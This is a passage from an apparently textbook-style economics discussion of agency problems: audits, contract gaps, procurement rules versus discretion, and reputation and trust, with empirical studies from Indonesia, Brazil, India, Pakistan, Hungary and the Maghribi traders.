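Even when officials knew they would be audited, the audits reduced the amount of missing money by only about a third. Officials still didn't know whether an audit would lead to punishment. Receipts may look correct even when half the gravel is missing, and auditors who suspect theft may not have enough evidence to prove it.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the checking themselves, by inviting more of them to the meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money. On average this made little difference. It reduced the amount missing from wages but not from materials, probably because workers know whether they were paid but cannot easily tell how much gravel is under a road.

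Brazil's federal government has used a public lottery since 2003 to choose which municipalities to audit, and some have been chosen more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used this to compare municipalities already audited with others facing their first audit. Auditors found 8 per cent less corruption in those with an earlier audit. An audit also made later legal action, such as a prosecution, about 20 per cent more likely. The researchers concluded that the improvement came mostly from officials' greater fear of legal and other penalties, and less from fear of losing elections.

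The 8 per cent measures only the extra effect of having already been audited. Officials in both groups knew that their municipality could come up in the next draw, so the comparison leaves out any honesty that the threat of an audit produced.

Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) studied a campaign against corruption in public hospitals in Buenos Aires. In 1996 a new city government began to collect and circulate the prices that hospitals paid for simple, standard supplies such as medical alcohol. Because the products were standard, a hospital that paid much more than the others would have to justify the difference. Prices fell by 15 per cent in the first nine months. They then rose again, but stayed about 10 per cent below their original level.

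The researchers also looked at the pay of the officials who bought the supplies. While the checks were most intense, hospitals with better-paid buyers paid no less for supplies than others. After the checks relaxed, those hospitals paid less, and a 10 per cent higher salary for the buyer was associated with prices at least 2 per cent lower. This fits Becker and Stigler's argument that an official's job must be worth more to him to keep him honest when he is less likely to be caught. The evidence is weaker than in Indonesia, because the campaign covered all the hospitals at once and other things may have affected prices.

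### Theft that the audit does not cover

An audit covers only some of the ways an agent can cheat, so he may switch to one it doesn't cover. If the shop manager can take 100 a month through false invoices or 80 by removing stock, but would attract attention by doing both, he will choose the invoices. If an audit then makes false invoices impossible, he will take stock instead. The audit reduces the owner's loss from theft by only 20 a month, but an auditor who looked only at invoices would report that the theft had stopped.

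Olken found that Indonesian officials gave more of the work on a road to family members when an audit was certain. An auditor can compare a receipt with a delivery, but hiring an official's cousin is not obviously improper. It may also do less harm than billing for goods that never arrive. If the cousin works as well as anyone else, the village still gets its road, though other villagers lose the chance of a wage.

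Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, examined a customs reform in the Philippines that increased inspections to stop one method of avoiding import duty. Importers used that method less, but they sent more goods through special zones where no duty was payable. Yang could not rule out that total avoidance stayed the same. Importers are not agents of the state, but an official or employee with several ways to cheat can also switch to another when audits target one.

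Auditors can make switching harder by varying what they check. They can also measure the result that the principal cares about instead of the paperwork. Olken's engineers examined the road itself, so they could tell how much money was missing without knowing how anyone had taken it. Digging up roads is expensive, and many services leave no physical product to inspect.

### Auditors who have a reason to look away

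Auditors are also agents. Shareholders rely on them to report what they find, but usually know even less about the audit than about the business. If the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who reports a problem may lose the client. This weakens deterrence even if the audit is thorough, because an unreported problem cannot lead to a penalty.

The studies that Dyck and colleagues cite do not support the impression, left by the Enron scandal, that Andersen was an unusually bad auditor. If Andersen was about as rigorous as its rivals, they were probably missing a similar amount of fraud. Auditors may have missed it because of a conflict of interest, or because fraud is hard to find at the price companies are willing to pay.

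*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the conflict of interest more directly, in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and under the ordinary system each plant chose and paid its own. Audit reports showed only 7 per cent of plants breaking the limit for particulates, such as soot, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent were breaking it.

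The researchers and the state's environmental regulator changed the rules for about half the plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements as a check, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants also began to pollute less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

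The experiment shows that the same kind of private auditor, doing the same kind of work, can report much more honestly under different rules. Because it changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from ending the plants' power to choose and pay their auditors. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much.

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress let US companies keep hiring and paying their own auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect those auditors. The board's budget for 2026 is $362.1 million, according to Thomson Reuters (2026), which is 9.4 per cent less than the year before and about 2 per cent of what companies spend on audit fees. Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* reports 37 completed enforcement actions in 2025, 27 per cent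 fewer than in 2024. The number may have fallen because auditors improved or because the board pursued fewer of the bad ones.

When a regulator chooses the auditors, as in Gujarat, the company loses its power over them, but the audit then depends on the regulator. A regulator who is friendly with the industry could assign lenient auditors or ignore their findings. The villages in Indonesia and the municipalities in Brazil did not choose their auditors either, and in both cases the central government wanted to know where its money had gone. An audit of the central government itself needs an auditor that the government cannot easily dismiss.

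## Contracts, rules and approvals that limit discretion

Auditors usually find a bad decision after the money has gone, but the shop owner can prevent some bad decisions by limiting what her manager may decide alone. She can write his duties into a detailed contract, or set a spending limit above which he has to ask her. For large purchases she can require competitive tendering, in which suppliers submit bids and the best offer wins, so that he cannot simply give the work to a friend. She can also require a second signature on every payment, or separate duties so that the person who orders the coats does not count them on arrival or pay the bill.

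Requiring a second signature on payments means that theft takes two people. If one employee in ten would approve a false invoice, and the two signatories are independent of each other, both would approve it in only one pair out of a hundred. Colleagues are rarely so independent, since a dishonest manager can choose a dishonest assistant. Honest payments also need both signatures, so the rule causes delays. If one employee in ten is slow or obstructive, 19 pairs out of a hundred will include at least one such person, which nearly doubles the chance of a delay.

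### Why contracts leave gaps

If a contract stated what the agent must do in every situation, he would have no discretion to abuse. But the parties can only write a clause for a situation they can foresee and describe, and to enforce it they have to prove to a court that the situation arose. Suppose the shop owner hires a workshop to sew winter coats. Neither side may foresee that a port strike will hold up the cloth. Both know that fashions will change, but they can't describe next year's coat before anyone has designed it. They can agree on "careful stitching", but if she finds the seams poor and the workshop finds them fine, a judge may be unable to tell who is right.

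Even a clause the parties could write may not be worth writing. If a lawyer charges 500 for a clause that would save 10,000 in a situation with a one-in-a-hundred chance of arising, the clause is worth only 100 on average. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) lists this among several reasons contracts are incomplete, and compares such contracts with the instructions people give to AI systems. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, or one side may notice a gap and keep quiet. A workshop that knows its cloth supplier is close to bankruptcy will not suggest a clause about late cloth, because the suggestion would alert the buyer.

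### Who decides when the contract is silent

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and Hart and John Moore (1990), argued that when a contract cannot cover every case, it matters who has the right to decide the others. Economists call this right a residual right of control. In this theory it comes with ownership, so the owner of a machine decides how to use it in any case the contract doesn't cover.

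Suppose the workshop's coats sell under a label. The workshop could spend 30 adapting its machines to the label's style, which would make the coats worth 50 more. The shop owner could spend 12 promoting the label, which would add another 20. Neither can prove in court how well the other has done its part, so they settle the price only when the coats are ready. By then, any money they invested has already been spent, and they split equally the gain from dealing with each other.

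If the shop owner owns the label, the workshop cannot sell the adapted coats to anyone else. It gets half of the extra 50, which does not cover the 30 it would spend, so it does not adapt its machines. The shop owner can take her label to another workshop, so she keeps the whole 20 from promoting it and does so. If the workshop owns the label, it could sell the coats to another shop and still earn, say, 30 of the extra 50. It gets that 30 plus half of the remaining 20, or 40 in all, so it adapts the machines. But the shop owner now gets at most 10 from promoting the workshop's label, so she stops promoting it.

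| Who owns the label | Workshop adapts its machines | Shop promotes the label | Joint gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | No | Yes | 8 |
| Workshop | Yes | No | 20 |
| Either, with a complete contract | Yes | Yes | 28 |

With these invented figures, the workshop should own the label, though the two businesses together are still 8 worse off than under a complete contract. If promotion added more value than adapting the machines, the shop owner should own it instead.

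The shop's owner has the right to decide whatever the manager's contract leaves open, and a spending limit sets which of those decisions he may make for her. Keeping too many of them takes up her time, and a manager whose orders she keeps changing has little reason to study what customers want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model of this effect, in which an agent has less reason to find things out if the principal can overrule him and knows enough to do so. The principal in the model can sometimes do better by staying uninformed, because the agent then knows that she will not interfere.

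### What a rule blocks

Most rules block some abuse and some good judgement. If the manager has to get three quotes for every purchase, he cannot quietly pay his brother-in-law double, but he also cannot buy on the spot from a supplier who is closing down and selling at half price.

Suppose each abusive purchase costs the owner 200, the rule prevents all of them, and it costs 30 in delay and lost bargains on each honest purchase. If a share *a* of purchases would be abusive, the rule is worthwhile when

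*200a > 30(1 − a)*,

which means that more than about 13 per cent of purchases would have to be abusive. If the manager can get round the rule half the time, for instance by inventing two of the quotes, the figure rises to 23 per cent. Abuse usually costs more on a large purchase, while the paperwork may be much the same, so it makes sense to apply stricter rules to large purchases than to small ones.

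### Waste that benefits no official

Public purchasing offers the best evidence on this exchange, because governments buy many standard goods and researchers can compare the prices. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, distinguish two kinds of waste. Active waste benefits the official who makes the decision, as when he overpays a supplier in return for a bribe. Passive waste brings him nothing. He may overpay because he is bad at finding a good price, or because red tape makes it difficult. (The supplier may gain in either case.)

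Bandiera, Prat and Valletti used a survey to study purchases by Italian public bodies. The survey, described in detail in Lotti, Muço and colleagues' *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* (2023), covered 6,068 purchases of 21 kinds of goods by 208 bodies. Some bodies consistently paid more than others for equivalent goods. According to a working-paper version of the study, *Active and passive waste in government spending* (2008), the central administration paid at least 22 per cent more than semi-autonomous agencies.

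Corrupt and incompetent officials can both pay high prices, so Bandiera and colleagues studied what officials did when they could buy elsewhere. In 2000 Italy set up a national purchasing agency, Consip, which negotiated prices with suppliers that any public body could use. An official who took bribes from his usual supplier would lose them by switching to Consip, while one who overpaid because good deals were hard to find would gain. If the bodies that had been paying the most were also the most likely to use Consip, their waste was probably passive. On this reasoning, the researchers estimated that 83 per cent of the waste was passive.

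Lotti and colleagues point out that central bodies used Consip more than local ones did, perhaps because the law had obliged them to for longer. If so, their use of it is weaker evidence that they were not taking bribes. But a body could avoid the obligation by declaring that Consip's products did not meet its needs.

If the estimate is roughly right, rules against bribery address about a sixth of the waste and may add to the rest. Information about prices seems to have helped more. After Consip entered a market, the prices that public bodies paid when they bought on their own fell by 22 per cent, and the fall did not depend on whether a Consip deal was still available. It came mostly from complicated goods, such as laptops, and from less competent buyers. Lotti and colleagues conclude that officials learned from Consip's published prices what they should pay. Published prices may also have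 discouraged bribery, as they seem to have done in the Buenos Aires hospitals.

### Fewer approvals in Pakistan

Unlike the Italian study, *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when officials need fewer approvals. The experiment took place in Punjab, a Pakistani province of 110 million people. Each government office there has a procurement officer who buys things like paper and cleaning products. He usually collects three quotes, chooses the cheapest and takes delivery. Then he sends the paperwork to the Accountant General, a federal agency that must approve the purchase before the supplier gets paid. Its staff can delay payment by asking for more documents.

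The researchers randomly divided the offices into four groups, and 587 offices took part. Officers in the first group received more autonomy. They could spend 100,000 rupees in cash (about $1,000, or a tenth of the average budget) without prior approval. For other purchases, the finance department issued a list of the documents the Accountant General could demand. In the second group, a committee ranked officers on value for money, and the top three-quarters received bonuses of half a month's to two months' salary. The third group had both autonomy and bonuses, and the fourth had neither. The researchers compared the prices of over 21,000 purchases of 25 standard goods, adjusting for differences such as paper weight.

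Autonomy cut prices by about 9 per cent without reducing quality. Bonuses cut them by about 3 per cent, which could be due to chance. Officers who had both did no better than those with autonomy alone.

The results depended on when the local branch of the Accountant General approved purchases. Offices lose any money they have not spent by the end of June, so a branch that holds up approvals until then has a lot of power over them. Where branches approved most purchases earlier in the year, autonomy made no difference, but bonuses cut prices by about 6 per cent. Where branches held up many purchases until June, bonuses achieved nothing and autonomy cut prices by as much as 15 per cent, or 20 per cent by another of the researchers' estimates. The researchers had not planned this comparison before the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. It is still plausible, since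 a bonus would not help an officer whose suppliers charge more because they expect to wait months for payment.

Late payment cannot explain the whole saving, since suppliers would have had to charge interest of 242 per cent a year for it to do so. Officers with autonomy spent 16 per cent more time on purchasing, but less of it negotiating approvals. They also cared less about whether a supplier could give them credit or help them deal with the Accountant General.

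These officers bought small amounts of standard goods, which leave little room for favouritism. They also had to enter their purchases in an online system, and their cash spending still faced an audit after the end of the year. The experiment therefore shows the effect of removing some advance approvals while keeping other controls.

### More favouritism in Hungary

Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, studied larger purchases and found that discretion made things worse. Until 2011, Hungarian officials had to use an open auction for most contracts. A reform then let them invite at least three firms of their choice instead, if they expected the contract to be worth less than 25 million forint (about $90,000). In Szucs's data on about 51,000 contracts from 2009 to 2014, excluding construction, the share awarded by invitation rose from about 3.5 per cent before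 the reform to more than half afterwards.

Officials estimated the value of each contract themselves, and after the reform a suspicious number of estimates fell just under 25 million. When a bidder had links to the governing party, officials chose the invitation procedure more often and were willing to give up more of the contract's value to be able to use it.

Szucs could not simply compare contracts on either side of the limit, because officials could adjust their estimates and the more corrupt ones had probably moved their contracts below it. He used the pattern of contract values before the reform to correct for this, and estimated that discretion raised prices by 8 per cent and led officials to choose firms that were 12 per cent less productive. A second method gave estimates of 6 and 10 per cent. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024),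 again finds higher prices and less productive firms, and shows that firms with connections to the governing party benefited.

These price effects leave out the time officials save by avoiding an auction. Strict control can also delay purchases. *Public Procurement Controls in Hungary* (Nyikos and Soós, 2017) finds that this often happens with the special checks on purchases made with European Union money.

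In Szucs's 2017 simulations, the best limit below which officials could avoid auctions was about 6 million forint, well below the actual limit but still above zero. Some discretion helped because the officials who most wanted to avoid auctions made their contracts smaller to get under the limit, which reduced spending on the worst purchases, and not because officials used discretion well on small contracts.

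Evidence from the Czech Republic is less clear. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) found that construction contracts clustered around the limits there too, but that final prices did not change when officials gained discretion. However, *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Baranek and Titl, 2024) found that favouring politically connected firms raised the price of a contract by 6 per cent of its estimated cost, with no gain in quality. The effect was smaller when the European Union paid part of the cost and a higher level of government oversaw the contract.

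### When approvals help

The Pakistani and Hungarian results are compatible if the effect of monitoring depends on whether the monitor is better than the person he monitors. Bandiera and colleagues set this out in a simple model in their Pakistan study. An officer or monitor is good if he wants a low price, and bad if he is corrupt or lazy. A good monitor restrains a bad officer. A bad monitor raises the price that a good officer pays, by causing delays or demanding a bribe. If both are bad, the supplier may have to bribe both, so the price can be higher than if the officer had acted alone.

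In an example that illustrates the model, the lowest possible price is 100, which a good officer pays if he acts alone or has a good monitor. A bad officer pays 123 alone and 113 under a good monitor. Under a bad monitor, a good officer pays 135 and a bad one 138. The table uses these prices to show when requiring a monitor's approval is worthwhile.

| Share of officers who are bad | Average price without approval | With a good monitor | With a bad monitor | Approval lowers prices if the share of bad monitors is below |
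|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 104.6 | 102.6 | 135.6 | 6% |
| 50% | 111.5 | 106.5 | 136.5 | 17% |
| 100% | 123 | 113 | 138 | 40% |

Approval helps when officers are more likely to abuse their discretion than monitors are to obstruct them. At these prices, the monitors have to be much better than the officers, because a good monitor saves at most 10 on a purchase while a bad one can add 35. Other prices would change the percentages, but in this model adding a monitor who is no better than the officer never helps.

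The Punjab results fit this condition, since autonomy saved money only where monitors were slow. The Hungarian reform removed open auctions, which limit an official's choice without giving another official the power to hold up each purchase. The Czech contracts funded with European money had overseers from a higher level of government, who may have had less reason to favour local firms.

It is harder to say in which countries strict rules will work. Bandiera and colleagues cite a study by Erica Bosio and others, which found that laws constraining procurement were effective in most low-income countries and harmful in richer ones. But in Punjab, which is poor, relaxing the rules saved money. A country's income may indicate how far to trust its purchasing officers, but the monitors usually come from the same society and face the same temptations.

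A monitor who checks purchases afterwards cannot hold them up, so an officer has less reason to bribe him. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, which summarizes the Pakistan study for policymakers, therefore recommends more autonomy combined with rigorous audits after the purchase. This works best for small, frequent purchases, where the auditor can catch a dishonest officer before he has done much damage. Approval in advance makes more sense for a project like a bridge, where a bad decision is expensive and hard to reverse.

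### Why rules accumulate

Governments keep many approvals even though these can cost more than they save. One possible reason, suggested by Bandiera and colleagues, is that a corruption scandal may do an organisation more harm than paying slightly high prices on thousands of purchases, even if the high prices waste much more money.

Blame is also easier to assign for a scandal than for a delay. After a scandal, investigators can usually name a rule that would have prevented it, and whoever is in charge can introduce that rule to show that he has acted. A delay has many small causes, and nobody can prove that a supplier would have charged less if he had expected to be paid on time. An official who abolishes a rule will be blamed for the next abuse and get little credit for the time saved.

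Suppose a department loses 1 million to a crooked contract once every ten years, or 100,000 a year on average. A new form would prevent this but would add 30 to the cost of each of the department's 10,000 purchases a year. The form would cost 300,000 a year, three times what it saves, but newspapers will report a crooked contract and not the cost of the form.

The officers in Punjab had similar reasons to put paperwork first. The government's stated aim was value for money, but when researchers asked officers what would damage their careers, the officers named incomplete documents as a severe problem much more often than overpaying.

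Bandiera and colleagues calculate that scandals would have to cost more than 10 million rupees for the strict rules in their experiment to be worthwhile. They also found that autonomy had not led to more purchases at extremely high prices. But a few hundred offices buying stationery are unlikely to produce a major scandal in two years, and price data cannot measure the loss of public trust that a scandal would cause.

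Nobody has shown how much of the growth in rules comes from scandals. Compliance work took only a slightly larger share of US wages in 2024 than in 2012, though that measure leaves out delays and purchases that officials abandoned. Rules may also multiply because people find ways around the existing ones. A government that saw many contracts valued just under 25 million forint might well write a new rule on estimating contract values, and someone would then have to check the estimates.

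## Reputation, shared norms and choosing trustworthy agents

Approvals slow down honest purchases as well as dishonest ones, so a principal can save a lot by finding an agent who behaves well without them. She can deal with someone who hopes for more of her business, or choose someone who would not want to cheat her. Either way she needs to check less, but she can safely deal with fewer people.

### Repeated dealing

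A merchant ships goods to an agent in a distant port, who sells them and sends back the money. The agent earns *w* on each voyage if he is honest. If he keeps the money, he gains *g* once, loses the merchant's business and earns only *v* in each later period from other work. The discount factor *δ* is how much a unit of money one voyage from now is worth to him today. It is lower if he is impatient or doubts that the merchant will still be trading.

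Honesty is worth *w + δw + δ²w* and so on, which adds up to *w/(1 − δ)*. Cheating is worth *g + δv/(1 − δ)*. He therefore stays honest if

*w ≥ (1 − δ)g + δv*.

Suppose he could steal 100 and would otherwise earn 10.

| Discount factor | Lowest pay that keeps him honest |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14.5 |
| 0.9 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant has to pay the agent 19, of which 9 is an agency rent. The merchant has to find out afterwards whether the agent cheated, but he doesn't need a supervisor. If an agent is worth 30 a voyage to the merchant, he will hire one only if the discount factor is above about 0.78. Below that, he hires no one and the trade doesn't take place.

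Repeated dealing also fails if both sides know which voyage will be the last. The agent has no future business to lose by cheating on that voyage, so the merchant will not hire him for it. The voyage before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. In practice people rarely know exactly when they will stop dealing with each other, but a merchant still has reason to be careful with an agent who is about to retire.

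### The Maghribi traders

An agent who only occasionally works for a merchant has little to lose by cheating him, unless other merchants hear about it. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the western part of the Muslim world who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. An agent in Palermo could tell a merchant in Cairo that his goods had sold for less than they had, and keep the difference. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the traders kept their agents honest by forming what he called a coalition, in which they shared news about agents and none of them would employ an agent who had cheated any other member.

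Greif argues that a merchant would turn away a capable agent who had cheated someone else, even if the merchant himself had lost nothing, because such an agent costs more to keep honest. Harbord (2006) restates the model in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*. In it, outside events sometimes force a merchant and his agent to part. An honest agent can then find another merchant, but a known cheat cannot. The job is therefore worth less to the cheat, so he needs higher pay to stay honest.

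To see how much this matters, suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the chance of forced separation after each voyage is 20%, and an honest agent looking for work has a 50% chance of finding it in any period. The other figures are as before.

| Agent | Lowest pay that keeps him honest |
|---|---|
| Honest, and merchants share news of cheating | 20 |
| Known cheat | 35 |
| Honest, but other merchants never hear of cheating | 68 |

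Merchants would rather pay an honest agent 20 than a known cheat 35, so they have a selfish reason to join the boycott. If other merchants never heard about cheating, an agent fired for it would soon find another post, and only very high pay would keep him honest. A merchant who gains 30 from an agent's work should therefore hire him only if merchants share news.

Harbord found a gap in this argument. In the model all agents are equally willing to cheat, so a merchant learns nothing about his agent by being robbed. If finding a replacement costs anything and other merchants did not see the theft, he does better to keep the thief, and agents who expect this will steal. Harbord points out that the real traders shunned an agent only until he compensated his victim, which gives the victim a reason to act. Compensation also does less harm when an accusation is mistaken, because merchants do not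 permanently lose a good agent. But it tempts merchants to make false accusations. The traders let people cheat a merchant who had been accused of cheating, which Harbord thinks may have discouraged false accusations.

#### Did the coalition exist?

Almost everything historians know about these traders comes from letters and other papers that a synagogue in Old Cairo stored instead of destroying, in case they contained the name of God. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) re-examined this evidence in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* and concluded that there had been no coalition. The traders registered partnerships in court and pursued debtors before both Jewish and Muslim judges. They also had Muslim partners, who had less to fear from a Maghribi boycott.

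News was also slow and unreliable. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. A trader in Palermo told his partner in Alexandria that he would never have gone into business with him if he had listened to what people said. Greif took the remark as a sign of regret, but it also shows that a bad reputation had not prevented the partnership.

In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts. He found at most four court cases over agents in his critics' sources. At most 10 of the more than 550 partners and agents in the relevant letters were Muslims. In twelfth-century Genoa, by contrast, people from elsewhere handled at least 18 per cent of the value that merchants sent abroad through agents.

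The two sides also disagree about individual letters. In one, Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, complains that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been" after being accused of embezzlement. Edwards and Ogilvie treated this as a legal case because the English translation mentions a court. Greif answered that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather.

Lawsuits may be rare because courts deter cheating or because courts are useless, as Greif observes, so their small number is weak evidence that reputation mattered. The letters are better evidence. About 15 per cent of their content is about how other traders behaved. When a merchant in Egypt accused his Tunisian agent of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who owed the agent money held it back, even though they were not parties to the dispute. A few such cases cannot show that all the traders would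 have punished an accused agent.

The two sides later moved somewhat closer. In the published version of their critique, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. Goldberg (2016), in *Trade and Institutions in the Medieval Mediterranean*, describes merchants who used both gossip and the law to manage distant agents. The most cautious reading is that reputation did much to keep agents honest among people who knew each other, with courts available if needed. The Maghribi case does not prove that traders can do without courts.

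If Greif is right, relying on reputation also discouraged the Maghribis from hiring outsiders. An outsider could not expect much future work from the group, so he had less reason to protect his reputation with its members and would have needed higher pay to stay honest. The Maghribis thought trade with the Christian world was the most profitable of all, yet Greif notes that they did not employ the Italian Jewish traders who were active at the time.

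Online marketplaces now show traders' reputations to strangers. Paul Resnick and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, had an established dealer sell matched pairs of vintage postcards, one under his usual name and the other under a new one. Buyers paid about 8 per cent more when they could see his record. Because the goods and the seller were the same, the difference comes from his reputation. The dealer would risk losing that reputation by cheating, but this probably wouldn't keep him honest if a buyer offered him a very large sum for something he did not have.

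### Hiring relatives

When an owner has no reliable information about strangers, she may hire a relative. She has known him for years, and he would find it hard to leave the family after stealing from it. He may also expect to inherit the business.

The owner's cousin is less likely to be the best person for the job, because she is choosing from a handful of people. The shop in the earlier example would yield 100 under its owner and 87 under a hired manager, after an agency cost of 13. If her cousin is entirely loyal but less able, and the shop would yield 80 under him, she should hire the outsider. If the agency cost of an outsider were 25, the shop would yield only 75 under the outsider, and she should hire her cousin. The shop would then yield 20 a year less than it would under her because she cannot trust strangers, but the shortfall would look like the result of poor management.

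*Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen et al., 2007) measured this loss in Denmark. Departing chief executives there were more likely to hand over to a relative if their first child was a boy. The paper used the child's sex to estimate the effect of appointing a relative, because it is a matter of chance and should not otherwise affect the firm. Simply comparing family successors with outsiders would be misleading, since families may keep control of particular kinds of firm. The paper found that appointing a relative reduced operating profit as a share of assets by at least four percentage points. Danes are unusually trusting, so an outsider was probably a better alternative there than in a country where managers often steal.

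### Agents who care about the result

An agent who wants what the principal wants needs less incentive pay. In the earlier model of the shop manager, the best share of output was 0.5 when both *c* and *rσ²* were 1. If he now values each pound the owner keeps half as much as a pound of his own, his effort becomes *b + 0.5(1 − b)* and the best share falls to 0.2. He supplies 0.6 units of effort instead of 0.5 and bears much less risk. The joint surplus rises from 0.25 to 0.40, even without counting the satisfaction he gets from helping her.

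Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, applied similar reasoning to schools, charities and public services. If people choose employers whose mission they share, these employers can rely less on bonuses. Jeffrey Carpenter and Erick Gong tested this in *Motivating Agents* (2016) by randomly assigning students to prepare letters for one of the two campaigns in the 2012 US presidential election. Students who supported their assigned campaign got much more done than those who opposed it, and payment for each letter mainly raised the opponents' output. The work was brief, so the experiment cannot show whether enthusiasm survives years in the same job.

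The principal still has to identify such people before she hires them, and anyone who wants the job can claim to believe in its mission. She can offer less money, hoping that only the committed will apply, but this may also put off able people. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Nava Ashraf and colleagues (2020) varied the recruitment posters for a new health job in rural Zambia, stressing career prospects on some and service to the community on others. The career posters attracted applicants who were on average less public-spirited, but the people hired through them were more talented and just as public-spirited as those hired through the service posters. They also did more work, and child malnutrition fell by about a quarter more in the areas they served.

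Honest people do not always choose the jobs where honesty matters most. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) asked students in India to roll dice in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. Students whose totals were suspiciously high were more likely to want a government job. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in Denmark, where dishonest students preferred better-paid work in private firms. Raising officials' pay gives them more to lose if they are caught, as Becker and Stigler argued, but the Danish results suggest that higher pay may also attract people who are more willing to cheat.

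### Professions

Professions try to produce trustworthy agents in larger numbers. Doctors and accountants train for years, learning what their colleagues would think of shoddy work, and in many countries they need a licence to practise. A patient who cannot judge her treatment can at least rely on her doctor to care what other doctors think.

Professionals may earn their colleagues' respect for work that doesn't meet the client's needs. An architect can win prizes for a building that is unpleasant to work in, and an academic can build a career on papers that matter only to a few rivals. A strong professional culture makes such people easier to trust in one sense, because they will work carefully without supervision, but the client has less influence over what they are careful about.

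A profession can also use its standards to keep out competitors. Morris Kleiner and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, studied American states that let nurse practitioners do more without a doctor's supervision. The price of a routine check-up for a child fell by 3 to 16 per cent, and the researchers found no sign that care got worse. States chose when to change their rules, so other changes could have contributed to the lower prices. Still, patients seem to have been paying partly for supervision they did not need.

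A licence does not remove the conflict of interest either. American estate agents need one, but they typically keep only a small part of any increase in a client's sale price. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson (2008) found that agents kept their own houses on the market about nine and a half days longer than similar houses belonging to clients, and sold them for about 3.7 per cent more. Agents' own houses may be better in ways the data do not record, but the pattern is consistent with agents advising clients to sell too soon.

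Norms within an occupation may even encourage cheating. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large bank to toss coins in private and report which tosses had won them money. Those who had first answered questions about their work in banking reported winning 58 per cent of tosses, while those who had answered questions about other things reported winning 52 per cent. Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2019) did not find this effect among bankers in other regions, so it may be specific to the bank in the first study.

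### Delegation where trust is scarce

In a firm too large for one person to run, trust affects who makes decisions. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2012), in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, asked managers at almost 4,000 firms in Europe, Asia and the United States how much a plant could decide without its headquarters, such as how much its manager could invest without permission. Firms gave their plants more freedom if their headquarters were in regions where more people say that most people can be trusted.

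Regions with more trust may also have better schools or courts, which could make delegation easier. The researchers therefore looked at multinational companies. Two plants in the same country have the same courts and recruit from the same population, but their owners may come from countries where people trust that population to different degrees. Plants had more freedom when people in the owner's country had more trust in people in the plant's country. The result held when the researchers used only the part of trust predicted by religious similarity. This is much better evidence than a comparison of regions, but countries that share a religion may also share business customs, and managers at head office may find it easier to delegate to people who work the way they do.

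#### Textile firms in India

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom et al., 2013) reports an experiment with 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants gave randomly chosen plants several months of free help with recording defects, maintaining machines, tracking stock and similar practices. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year compared with the other plants. The researchers concluded that the firms had not adopted these methods earlier mainly because the owners did not know about them or doubted that they would be profitable. The productivity lost for those reasons was not an agency cost, since an owner can be unaware of a good method even when the staff are loyal.

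Distrust helps explain why better-run firms had not driven the others out of business. Families owned all the firms, and the owners made important decisions themselves or left them to relatives. They feared, for instance, that a hired manager would overpay a friend for yarn and take a share of the money. The courts were so slow that an owner had little hope of recovering the money. The family's time therefore limited how far a firm could grow. A firm's number of employees had a correlation of 0.69 with the number of brothers and sons available to run it, but only 0.22 with the quality of its management.

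Plants were chosen at random for the consulting, so the estimate of its effect is fairly secure, though the comparison included only 20 plants. The finding about families lacks this support because nobody assigned brothers and sons to firms at random. A large workforce does not cause an owner to have more sons, so reverse causation is unlikely. But richer families might have both bigger firms and more relatives in the business, and with only 17 firms, a few unusual cases could change the result.

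An earlier version of the paper, from 2011, reports that owners left more decisions to their plant managers after receiving the consulting, apparently because better records made theft easier to notice. Easier monitoring made these owners more willing to rely on outsiders, although monitoring and trust are often thought of as alternatives.

#### The cost to the whole economy

If distrust keeps good firms small, less efficient ones keep customers they would otherwise lose. Ufuk Akcigit, Harun Alp and Michael Peters estimated the resulting economic loss in India in *Lack of Selection and Limits to Delegation* (2021). In their model, an owner has a fixed amount of time, so as the firm grows, each part of it gets less attention unless the owner hires managers. Where hired managers are less useful, owners have less reason to expand. They set the model's parameters to match data on American and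 Indian plants and the results of the textile experiment.

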